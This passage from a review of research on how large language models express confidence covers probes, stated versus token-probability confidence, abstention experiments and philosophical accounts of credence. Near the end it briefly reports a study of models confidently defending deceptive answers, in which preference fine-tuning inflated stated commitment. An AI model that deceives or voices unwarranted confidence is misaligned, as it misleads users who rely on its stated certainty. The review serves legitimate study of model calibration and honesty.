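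Other work suggests that stated confidence is sometimes a cruder judgement. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used probes to detect that a model was working from corrupted input, and found that the model's stated confidence amounted to a yes-or-no judgement of whether the output looked plausible. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that distillation, which trains one model on another's output, can change a reasoning model's internal confidence without necessarily changing how decisively it writes.

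### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, make the most explicit case that the model's report is at fault, calling the problem a "readout failure". They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, asking each question 50 times to estimate how often the model got it right. In the Qwen model, a probe on the activations predicted this rate with a correlation of 0.80 under a prompt that never mentioned confidence.

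They trained another probe to predict stated confidence and compared the directions that the two probes used. A direction here is a pattern of weights across the activations, and the usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two of them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine similarity between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

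A near-right angle between the accuracy and confidence directions is weak evidence that they are separate, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to right angles. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions for each quantity and removed them from the activations. Without the accuracy directions, the probe for stated confidence kept 96 to 99% of its R². Without the confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96%, so the separation is strong but not complete. Some separation is expected anyway when stated confidence tracks accuracy poorly, since probes for two nearly unrelated quantities are unlikely to share a direction.

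The relation between the directions for high confidence and high accuracy also depended on the prompt. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the two directions aligned weakly, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result therefore doesn't contradict the better calibration of reasoning models, which write their reasoning before they give a score.

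The researchers used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each question, then steered its stated confidence towards that estimate. On maths problems, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral, from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. This shows that the activations contain enough information for a calibrated score and that steering can make the model state one, but not that the model had a belief it was failing to express. The researchers trained the probe on graded answers, and they could have shown users its estimate directly.

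Miao and Ungar's results are also somewhat at odds with Kumaran and colleagues' results from Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues found an internal source for stated confidence, while Miao and Ungar found an internal estimate of accuracy that has little effect on stated confidence. If both are right, a model might report its stored signal quite faithfully and still be badly calibrated, because that signal is not mainly an estimate of accuracy. In separate work, Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a sign of readiness to commit to an answer.

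### How far the evidence reaches

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five Qwen2.5 models to predict whether repeated answers to a question would disagree. On factual questions, the probes did better than chance from very early layers. But in 9 of 11 combinations of model and dataset, those early probes did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question. At the best of 21 depths, the probes beat that classifier in all 11 combinations, although choosing the best depth gives them an advantage.

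*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controlled directly for question difficulty. With that control, early in the model's reasoning, its activations added little to predictions of which questions it would get right. They could still be used to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which difficulty alone cannot do.

Sometimes the internal signal may just be token probability. In tests on code, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found that a probe on Qwen2.5-Coder had an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the probability of the model's output. A probe's reading may also change during a conversation. In dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that the reading moved with the answer the model kept.

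The intervention experiments avoid some of these problems, but they cover few models. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B and on Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. They had suppressed written reasoning in Gemma, so they used Magistral to test whether the finding holds when a model reasons in writing. Patching and swapping at the line break still worked, but noising there did not, apparently because the reasoning text held further copies of the signal. All three models have open weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can run such experiments on GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo, which gave the constant scores of 100.

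If those models store a confidence when they answer, that would help explain the effects of wording that Pawitan and Holmes found. "Please think again carefully" came after the answer, so it could not change the activations at the answer or just after it. A signal stored there would have been the same for every version of the prompt, and the wording could only have affected how the model used it. But Mistral Large 2's persistence depended so heavily on the prompt that any stable signal it stored must have had little control over whether it kept its answers. Kumaran and colleagues did not measure persistence, and they did not vary the wording of the request within each format.

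The experiments also do not show that stored confidences obey the laws of probability, because each prompt contained one answer and each intervention changed only the confidence in that answer. A model could store confidences in two incompatible answers that add up to more than 100%, and perfectly accurate reports of those confidences would be inconsistent too.

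## The view that models have several confidence signals

If a model's stated confidence has a real internal source that is not mainly an estimate of accuracy, that source may serve some other function. On this view, stated confidence and token probability disagree because they measure different things, as a car's speedometer and fuel gauge do. High stated confidence alongside a low token probability is then not a contradiction, and the model has no single sense of confidence that could be coherent or incoherent.

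*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on the same items. This gap in averages doesn't show that the two measure different things, since a thermometer that reads 25 degrees too high still measures temperature. Better evidence would be that each measure predicts something the other does not, which Kumaran looked for in a June 2026 preprint.

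### Answering, rating, then committing or abstaining

The design comes from experiments on rodents. The animal smells a mixture of two odours, goes left or right depending on which is stronger, and then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again.

In the version for language models, the model first answers a multiple-choice question. In a separate session, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, using either the ten confidence phrases from the earlier studies or a number from 0 to 100. In a third session, it sees the question and answer again, without the rating, and chooses whether to show the answer to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". The model isn't told in the first two sessions that it will be able to abstain.

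Kumaran also recorded the token probability of the chosen option, after refitting the temperature on separate questions. Four models answered without written reasoning: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B. Each was given factual questions with four options and harder science questions with ten, making eight combinations of model and dataset. In all eight, the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

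The main result is the decision-truth gap:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The AUROC for abstention is how often an answer the model committed to has higher confidence than one it withheld. GPT-4o's numerical scores on the factual questions predicted abstention better than correctness, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.60.

| Measure | Median gap | Combinations with a gap above 0.05 |
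|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten phrases | +0.13 | 7 of 8 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | +0.20 | 6 of 7 |
| Calibrated token probability | +0.018 | 2 of 8 |

The second row leaves out Gemma 4 on the science questions, where nearly every score was 100.

The gap did not depend on the wording of the abstention prompt. The standard prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Without that warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on the factual questions fell from 72% to 35%. The median gaps over all eight combinations changed little, to +0.16 for the ten phrases and +0.01 for token probability.

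The measures differ mostly in how well they track correctness. From the AUROCs in the preprint, the median for predicting abstention is about 0.74 for stated confidence across the ten phrases and 0.72 for token probability. For predicting correctness, the medians are about 0.60 and 0.72, so token probability is considerably better at picking out right answers.

Stated confidence does, however, help predict abstention in ways the other measures don't. When Kumaran used all the measures together to predict abstention, a median of 34% of the explained variation was attributable only to the better of the two stated measures, compared with 11% for token probability. For predicting correctness, the stated measures' unique contribution was a median of only 2%.

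### Is abstention just a cut-off?

A simpler explanation for the gap requires no separate commitment signal. Suppose a model's stated confidence is a poor estimate of whether its answer is right, and the model abstains whenever that estimate falls below 70%. Stated confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, no matter how badly it predicts correctness.

Kumaran acknowledges this and compares two accounts. In the first, stated confidence $V$ is evidence of truth $T$ plus noise $e$. In the second, it is the same evidence plus a commitment component $D$ that is unrelated to correctness:

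$$V = T + e \qquad \text{or} \qquad V = T + D$$

In both accounts, the model abstains when $V$ falls below a cut-off.

To tell the two accounts apart, Kumaran used token probability as a stand-in for $T$, fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence from it, and kept the residual, the part of each rating that the line does not predict. The argument is that the residual is only noise if the first account is right, so it should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If the second account is right, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness.

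The results matched the second prediction. For the ten phrases, the residual predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Removing stated confidence from token probability instead left a residual that predicted both (0.63 for abstention and 0.69 for correctness).

However, the first account does not actually predict what Kumaran says it does. If the model applies its cut-off to $V$, and $V$ includes noise, then the noise affects the decision. An invented model with 400 answers shows the problem:

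| Token probability | Noise | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | +10 | 85 | 100 | 80 | Commit |
| Low | +10 | 75 | 100 | 50 | Commit |
| High | −10 | 65 | 100 | 80 | Abstain |
| Low | −10 | 55 | 100 | 50 | Abstain |

This model has a noisy estimate of truth and a cut-off at 70, but no commitment signal. Its stated confidence still has an AUROC of 0.58 for correctness and 1 for abstention, a gap of +0.42. Removing the part of stated confidence that token probability explains leaves a residual of +10 or −10, which predicts abstention perfectly and correctness at chance, the pattern that is supposed to reveal $D$.

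The models gave their ratings and made their decisions in separate sessions, so an error that arose only in choosing a number could not have affected the decision. But a false answer may look plausible to the model in both sessions, which would raise the rating and make the model more willing to commit. The residual analysis can't distinguish this kind of recurring error from readiness to commit, so it does not rule out the rival account.

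Kumaran gives particular weight to the combinations in which the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, and as low as 0.40. In these, answers with higher residual confidence were less likely to be right. This is good evidence that the residual is not a sign of correctness that token probability missed. It is weaker evidence for a commitment component, because the AUROC can also fall below 0.5 if the two measures share an influence unrelated to correctness. Subtracting token probability from stated confidence can then remove more of the signal about correctness than stated confidence contained.

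The size of the effect also varied a lot. After the subtraction, the ten-phrase ratings kept 91% of their power to predict abstention on the factual questions for Gemma 4, but only 17% for GPT-4o.

Changing the consequences of a mistake could distinguish the two accounts. If a wrong answer had worse consequences while the evidence stayed the same, readiness to commit should fall, but an estimate of truth should not. The cautious and neutral prompts did change the apparent consequences, but only after the models had given their ratings.

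### Reasoning models

The gap also appeared in four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with its reasoning switched on. Kumaran tested them on four datasets, where their accuracy ranged from 7% to 94%. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 pairings of model and dataset, with a median of +0.16 across all 16. The exception was Kimi K2 Think on Humanity's Last Exam, where almost all its ratings were at the top of the scale. On the science questions, GPT-oss-120B's ratings predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.77, which is good for stated confidence, but they predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.96.

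The evidence on token probability is much more limited here, as it was available in only seven combinations. Its median gap was close to zero, but it was a poor guide to truth. A reasoning model has often settled on an answer by the time it finishes reasoning, so nearly all the probability goes to one option. On two datasets, Kumaran tried to avoid this by cutting the reasoning at 95% of its length and asking for the current answer. Even so, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations. Removing token probability from the ratings therefore removes little of the evidence of truth, so the residual analysis is less informative than it was for the other models.

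The rating prompt and the decision prompt both included the model's written reasoning. Persuasive reasoning for a wrong answer could raise the rating and make the model more likely to commit to that answer, even if the model had no separate commitment signal.

### Activations in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

Kumaran also trained probes on activations just after the answer, where earlier experiments had located a source of stated confidence. At that point, the model had not yet seen the abstention prompt. One probe predicted whether the answer was right, and another predicted whether the model would later abstain. Their best AUROCs were about 0.66 for correctness and 0.94 for abstention in Gemma 4, and 0.64 and 0.95 in Gemma 3.

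Most of this information appeared only once the model had an answer. In Gemma 4, the probes at the end of the question reached just 0.53 for correctness and 0.68 for abstention. The activations after the answer also predicted abstention better than all three confidence measures combined, by about 0.12 in Gemma 4 and nearly 0.30 in Gemma 3.

A probe should predict abstention somewhat better than correctness, because whether an answer is right depends on facts the model may not have, while the decision to abstain depends only on the model and its prompt. These models also ran at a temperature of 0, so the question and answer largely fixed the decision in advance. A probe could therefore predict the decision from information about the question and answer in the activations, even if the model had not yet computed anything like a readiness to commit.

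In Gemma 4, the activations fell into two clusters along the abstention probe's direction. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which the model abstained. Kumaran takes this as evidence that the model has a nearly all-or-nothing signal. The clusters are weaker evidence than the AUROC, because a probe with thousands of inputs tends to push apart the two classes it was trained on, while the AUROC comes from answers held out of training.

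While Gemma 4 was deciding whether to abstain, Kumaran steered it along the direction for stated confidence, after removing the part that overlapped with the direction for token probability. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, and steering towards high confidence made it abstain less often, though the effect was smaller. This is causal evidence that something in stated confidence besides token probability can influence abstention. The experiment doesn't identify what that is, since a faulty estimate of truth could have the same effect.

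The direction specific to token probability also changed how often Gemma 4 abstained, so more than one signal affects abstention. In Gemma 3, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 in the relevant layers, which made them too similar to separate cleanly. The evidence for separate internal signals is therefore stronger in Gemma 4 than in Gemma 3.

### Follow-ups and related findings

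The preprint has a single author, who took its abstention method and the choice of where to probe Gemma from two earlier studies he or she also led. Independent replication would therefore be valuable, especially of the steering experiments.

In a July 2026 follow-up, *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues looked more closely at the token-based signal. They gave models simple visual choices, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast, and measured the difference between the two answers' logits. If this difference reflects noisy evidence, then as the task gets easier it should grow on right answers and shrink on wrong ones, because a mistake on an easy item happens only when noise pushes the evidence just past the boundary between the two answers. They found this pattern in nearly all the visual tests and when models compared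 city populations, but not in questions about complex scenes.

On the contrast task, a simple cut-off on the logit difference matched a Qwen model's decisions to answer or abstain on 91.6% of trials, so one signal was almost enough to explain them. But the cut-off was stricter than instructed. The model was told to abstain unless its answer had at least a 60% chance of being right, yet it withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 91.2% of those were correct. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that stated confidence may belong to a second level, at which the model evaluates its own answer.

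*Not One Belief* is the closest thing to an outside reply, and it extends the idea to conversations. When a user asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, its average stated confidence fell by 0.10, the token probability of its answer rose by 0.14, and P(True) hardly changed. When the user argued for a wrong answer, P(True) fell by 0.26 and token probability rose slightly. *Not One Belief* concludes that measures that respond to different interventions and disagree on the same conversation can't all estimate one underlying confidence.

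Two measures moving in opposite directions doesn't establish that a model has several confidence signals, because faulty measures of the same signal can do that too. Token probability, for example, may rise only because the answer is already in the conversation and is easy to repeat. The comparison was also exploratory, and the exact pattern was specific to Qwen2.5-7B. Phi-4's stated confidence rose where Qwen's fell. But the measures also disagreed in other models.

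Ghosh and colleagues likewise found that stated confidence, sampling agreement and probes did not behave like interchangeable measures of one quantity. Sampling agreement was the most informative. Its resolution, which is how much accuracy differs between answers with different confidences, was about twice that of stated confidence, but it took about ten times as much computation.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) gives separate evidence for distinguishing commitment from belief. Models rated how true they thought their deceptive answers were and how confidently they would defend them. Fine-tuning on preferences raised the reported commitment but barely changed the reported belief. Kumaran similarly suspects, but did not test, that training may reward confidence that regulates a model's style and caution without tying it closely to correctness.

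Kim and Kang found that which signal looks better can depend on how one measures it, even for the same answers, which is a reason for caution about all such comparisons. The multiple-choice format in the commitment study suits token probability unusually well because the whole answer is a single token.

### What a stated 90% would mean

Kumaran and the sceptics agree that when a model states 90% confidence, the number is not mainly an estimate of its chance of being right. In the models without written reasoning, correctness accounted for at most 5% of the variation in the ten-phrase ratings after controlling for the model's later decision, while the decision accounted for 11% to 48%. They disagree about whether the number is meaningless. Kumaran holds that a stated 90% is informative about what the model will do next, and that it still counts as a kind of confidence, because a subjective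 estimate can be badly calibrated and still be an estimate.

The view that models have several confidence signals is closer to the idea of faulty reporting than it first appears. If a prompt asks how likely an answer is to be correct and the model instead reports its readiness to commit to that answer, the number is useful, but a user who takes it literally will still be misled.

If stated confidence measures a readiness to commit to an answer, it is at most a readiness to give that answer when nobody objects. At least one of the GPT models that Pawitan and Holmes tested reversed most of the answers it had scored at 100. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models stuck to answers in which they had low confidence and gave up answers in which they had high confidence. One could propose another signal for how models behave under challenge, but a theory that adds a signal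 for every mismatch becomes very hard to refute.

Even if the signals are separate, so that different measures need not agree, stated scores should still be stable across prompts and probabilistically coherent. There is no obvious reason why readiness to commit should follow the laws of probability, but in Kumaran's prompt, as in most requests for confidence, the model was asked for a probability.

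## The view that the measurements cannot settle the question

Asking a model for a probability doesn't guarantee that the number it gives measures a degree of belief. Keeling and Street, who work at Google Research, doubt that the usual measurements can tell us what a model believes, or how strongly. They defend three claims:

- Researchers who say that a model is 75% confident generally mean it literally.
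- It is plausible that models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
- Even if models have credences, present techniques may fail to track them, in which case most statements about a model's confidence are false.

If the last claim is right, the conflicting results that Pawitan and Holmes found could come from poor instruments, but consistent results would also prove little.

### Literal claims about confidence

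Keeling and Street argue that "the model is 75% confident" is not shorthand for a token probability, because researchers attribute confidence to models about all sorts of propositions, not only about which word comes next.

It could also mean that some procedure extracts the number 75% from the model, and that the number is useful whether or not it reflects anything the model believes. That would be enough for a hospital deciding which of a model's answers a doctor should check. But many researchers who develop these measures say they want honest models. They worry that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person, and this worry makes sense only if the model might have a confidence of its own that differs from the one it reports.

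Pawitan and Holmes also seem to mean their conclusion literally. A model's scores could be useful or useless whether or not it has an "internally coherent sense of confidence".

### Internal states or choices

There are two main accounts of what a credence is. On the mentalist account, it is a real psychological state that, together with the agent's desires, causes the agent's behaviour. On the behaviourist account, common in economics, it is a number that an observer derives from the agent's choices. Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility with a single credence function, even if nothing inside the agent corresponds to that function. One axiom is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

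What counts as evidence depends on which account of confidence we accept. A behaviourist would look for consistent choices, such as among bets on who directed a film, and would not need to examine the model's internals. A mentalist would treat those choices as clues to an internal state and would want to know whether such a state produced them.

Keeling and Street think that researchers have the mentalist notion of credence in mind, because the researchers mostly cite models' reports and answer frequencies rather than patterns of choice, and hope to learn how the models process information. On this reading, a model's credences are the same kind of state as a person's, but realised in a computer instead of a brain.

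The case that language models have credences, or degrees of confidence, is incomplete. Keeling and Street set aside what models say about their own confidence, because a system that has learned to mimic human language would talk that way whether or not it had credences. They look instead for the best explanation of a model's abilities. A model that finds its way around a simulated environment and then describes the layout might have credences about where things are, or it might rely on statistical patterns in language.

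Probes that predict whether a statement is true help somewhat to settle the question, but a probe would also succeed if the model had desires about those statements whose strength happened to correlate with their truth. Even a belief-like representation of true and false might not include a degree of confidence. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that work of this kind has paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge.

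### Objections to stated confidence and sampling agreement

Because stated confidence is sampled text, a model with a credence of exactly 0.8 might or might not say 80%. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report cannot directly indicate a credence. This objection is modest on its own, because one can ask the model many times and see where its answers cluster. People may also report the same credence with slightly different numbers on different occasions.

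Repeated asking is a form of sampling, though, and the user's settings affect the results. Suppose that a model can answer only "Yes" or "No", and that at a temperature of 1 it gives them probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30:

| Setting | Share of "Yes" in many samples |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% |
| Temperature 1 | 70% |
| Temperature 2 | 60% |
| Temperature 1, top-p sampling with p = 0.6 | 100% |

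Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. Here the probability of "Yes" alone exceeds 0.6, so the model never outputs "No". The model is the same in every row, and its credence, if it has one, is presumably the same too.

Keeling and Street's partial fix is to sample at the training temperature and without restriction (top-p with p = 1), so that answers appear in the proportions the model has learned. This doesn't explain why those proportions should reflect the model's credences. A model might represent a popular myth as false and still often repeat it, because text about the subject often repeats it.

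The choice of temperature is also less clear for chat models, since later training changes the probabilities the model learned from text. Kadavath and colleagues found that a higher temperature can make such a model better calibrated. But that temperature does not necessarily reveal the model's credences, because the model might really be overconfident.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) may supply part of the missing explanation. It reports that when researchers trained models to predict their own accuracy, the models' confidence on unfamiliar questions tracked the consistency of their answers more closely than their correctness. The paper argues that confidence should reflect self-consistency because a model has access only to its own beliefs, not to the truth. So models can carry information about their own consistency, but treating consistent answers as beliefs assumes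 the link that Keeling and Street want explained.

### From token probabilities to propositions

Token probabilities attach to strings of text, while credences attach to propositions. To get from one to the other we need what Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. They consider three, which give different results for the same model. Suppose these are its probabilities for the next token after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" (the numbers are invented):

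| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Other affirmations, such as "Sure" | 0.10 |
| "No" and other denials | 0.15 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| "Unsure" | 0.08 |
| Unrelated tokens | 0.05 |

The simple principle takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence, which gives 0.50. But "Sure" means the same thing here, so the additive principle includes all affirmations and gives 0.60. It still counts the unrelated tokens against the proposition, as if they were denials. The normalised principle therefore compares only affirmations and denials:

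$$cr(X) = \frac{A}{A + D} = \frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.15} = 0.80$$

Here $A$ is the total probability of affirmations and $D$ that of denials.

Keeling and Street reject this principle too, because it ignores "Probably" and "Unsure", which also express attitudes towards the proposition. Including them would mix two scales, the probability of a token and the degree of confidence that the token expresses. There is no obvious way to combine a 50% chance of "Yes" with a 12% chance of "Probably". Token probabilities also change when the same question is worded differently, so any such principle has to favour one wording over others that mean the same.

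*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) defines credence in essentially the normalised way and deliberately leaves out hedged answers. If a phrase such as "I am certain" helped determine a model's credence, we couldn't properly test whether the model says it only when its credence is high. Leaving out hedges is reasonable when they are rare. But if a model gave "Probably" a probability of 0.95, "Yes" 0.04 and "No" 0.01, its credence would again be 0.80, based on only a twentieth of its probability.

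Hofweber and colleagues also distinguish having credences from having rational ones. By their definition, a model whose credences in a statement and its negation don't add up to 1 is irrational but still has credences. So models could have credences even if Pawitan and Holmes are right that they lack a coherent sense of confidence.

The definition's proponents accept that it assumes the model has beliefs and isn't lying about them. Hofweber and colleagues think that a model trained only to predict text generally has no beliefs, because the function of its internal states is to match the text, not to be true. Training for truthfulness could change that.

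### Standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, resist a similar argument. A system's goal doesn't determine how it achieves that goal. Evolution favoured reproductive success, and people came to track the truth, at least in some areas, as a by-product. A model could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

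They propose to look for beliefs inside the model, partly because the usual ways of eliciting honest beliefs from people depend on rewards. For example, an experimenter can ask a person for the probability $x$ that a statement is true, then pay them $1 - (1 - x)^2$ dollars if it is true and $1 - x^2$ dollars if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.8 expects to earn 84 cents by honestly reporting 80%, but only 80 cents by reporting 100%. A language model can't receive the money, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could.

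Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for an internal representation, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on settled questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys the laws of logic or probability, works for combinations of statements, and doesn't change when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same.
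- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who asked how we could work out what another creature thinks, held that a creature must have some coherence to have beliefs at all. If a model strongly affirmed that seven is larger than two and strongly denied that two is smaller than seven, it would be hard to say what it believed about the two numbers. People aren't perfectly coherent either, so the condition can only be that beliefs are coherent enough.

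Coherence is also convenient to test, because the tester doesn't need to know the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model's credences in the two possibilities should add up to 1.

However, coherence is not enough to identify beliefs, because many other properties fit the same pattern. A probe that outputs 0.9 for a statement and 0.1 for its negation may be measuring the model's own belief, or it may be measuring whether most Westerners believe the statement. Representing what most Westerners believe would help a model predict their writing.

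Requiring accuracy as well doesn't solve this, since popular opinion is mostly right on settled questions. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier tested an apparently accurate probe built by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so it wasn't detecting a general representation of truth.

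The standards give little guidance on whether beliefs must persist over time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must remain stable during a conversation, and note that philosophers agree less about such requirements than about coherence at a single time. A model that abandons an answer when asked to think again therefore hasn't clearly failed a condition for having beliefs.

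### What consistent and inconsistent results would show

Inconsistent measurements don't prove that a model has no credences. For example, when Mistral Large 2's persistence changed with the prompt, the simplest explanation may be that persistence is a bad measure of confidence. Concluding that credences are absent, or merely incoherent, requires assuming that the measure tracks them.

This defence can go too far if researchers blame the instrument for every incoherent result, because then no result could reveal an incoherent model. They need an independent reason to trust a measure, such as evidence that the model uses the state being measured. Davidson and Lewis's condition also limits the defence. If every reasonable measure, including internal ones, gave readings with no pattern, the word "credence" would have little left to describe.

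Consistent measurements would not prove that models have credences either. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes to read degrees of belief from 12 models on cities, medical treatments and word meanings. The readings were rarely exactly coherent, but the median adjustment needed to make them fit the study's version of probability theory was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject. However, the researchers trained the probes on statements labelled by consistent rules, so some of the coherence may come from the labels rather than the models.

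The link they found with behaviour is more persuasive. For each statement that a model seemed to believe, they estimated how often the belief would survive if the model accepted some other statement that it didn't reject. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, beliefs that scored lower on this test shifted more, on average, when a user repeatedly challenged the model, even among beliefs of equal strength. A probe that picked up nothing relevant to the model's answers would be unlikely to predict these shifts. But the result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the models used what the probes read.

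### Whether the causal experiments answer the sceptics

The interventions in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* go further, because changing a model's activations just after an answer changed the confidence it later stated. They also avoid Keeling and Street's objection about temperature and sampling method, since neither setting affects the activations a model computes for a fixed text. These results make it more plausible that an internal state helps cause models' confidence reports.

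The interventions don't establish that the state is a credence. If Kumaran is right that stated confidence reflects a readiness to commit to an answer, the signal would resemble Keeling and Street's example of a desire that happens to correlate with truth. It would be real and affect behaviour, but it would not be a degree of belief. The interventions mainly test use, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards, and leave coherence and uniformity largely untested. They also don't show that sampling agreement or token probability measures credence, since a model could have an internal confidence that neither of them tracks.

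### Credence as a pattern in behaviour

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start instead from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used 16 prompts to elicit probability judgements or decisions about one uncertain fact.

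They then tested whether a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief in that fact, could account for all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assumed

$$\ln\frac{P_j}{1 - P_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1 - z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $P_j$ is the probability of deciding "yes". The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ set how high $z$ must be before "yes" becomes the likelier decision, and how sharply the model switches. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

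Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined. On this evidence, stated confidence is a better measure of whatever guides these models' decisions than Keeling and Street's objection suggests.

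For the most capable models, the formula's predictions remained accurate for subjects and ways of posing the decision that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting it. That is easier to explain if $z$ works like a degree of belief than if it is something vaguer, such as how alarming a patient's record looks. The test is still narrow, since it concerns one fact per case and doesn't check whether credences in related propositions fit together. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and deny that models have beliefs. A mentalist would want to know what inside the model corresponds to $z$.

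Their results also raise a new problem for sampling agreement. They had two models reason about each case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Keeling and Street presume that credences are encoded in the model's weights, but a model may form a new credence in each run. If so, a 50–50 split among 100 answers could come from a model that is undecided in every run, or from one that becomes nearly certain in every run but favors each side in half of them. Setting the temperature to 1 doesn't distinguish these two possibilities.

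## What prompt effects, overconfidence and weak token links show

Even if stated confidence, token probability and persistence all measure a model's credences reasonably well, the results that Pawitan and Holmes report might not show incoherence. They base their verdict on prompt effects and overconfidence, and the weak link between stated scores and token probability further supports it. Prompt effects and this weak link are relevant to different kinds of coherence, while overconfidence by itself is not relevant to any.

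### Overconfidence without incoherence

Suppose someone assesses 100 unrelated claims, giving each a 95% probability and its denial 5%, and 65 of the claims turn out to be true. She is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Her probabilities are still coherent, because those for each claim and its denial add up to 100% and a single probability function fits them all.

Betting shows the difference. If she risks 95 dollars to win 5 on every claim, she wins 65 times, loses 35 times and ends up 3,000 dollars down. Her numbers alone didn't guarantee that loss, because she would have made money if 96 of the claims had been true. But someone who gave a claim 95% and its denial 15% would pay 95 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true and 15 cents for one worth a dollar if it is false, and would lose 10 cents either way.

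So a coherent model's scores need not match its accuracy. Pawitan and Holmes may have meant something else, since they also say that the least charitable interpretation is that the models don't recognise how true their answers are. Discrimination is a better test of that, and their results on it are mixed. A constant score of 100 on the formal fallacies can't separate right answers from wrong ones. But on causal judgement, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time when it gave a score of 95 or more and 60% of the time when it gave a lower one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was 72% and 71% in the same two groups, so its scores carried almost no information about whether it was right.

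Models can still be very overconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with ten options. They got 16% to 29% of the questions right, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. On four easier tests, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probability.

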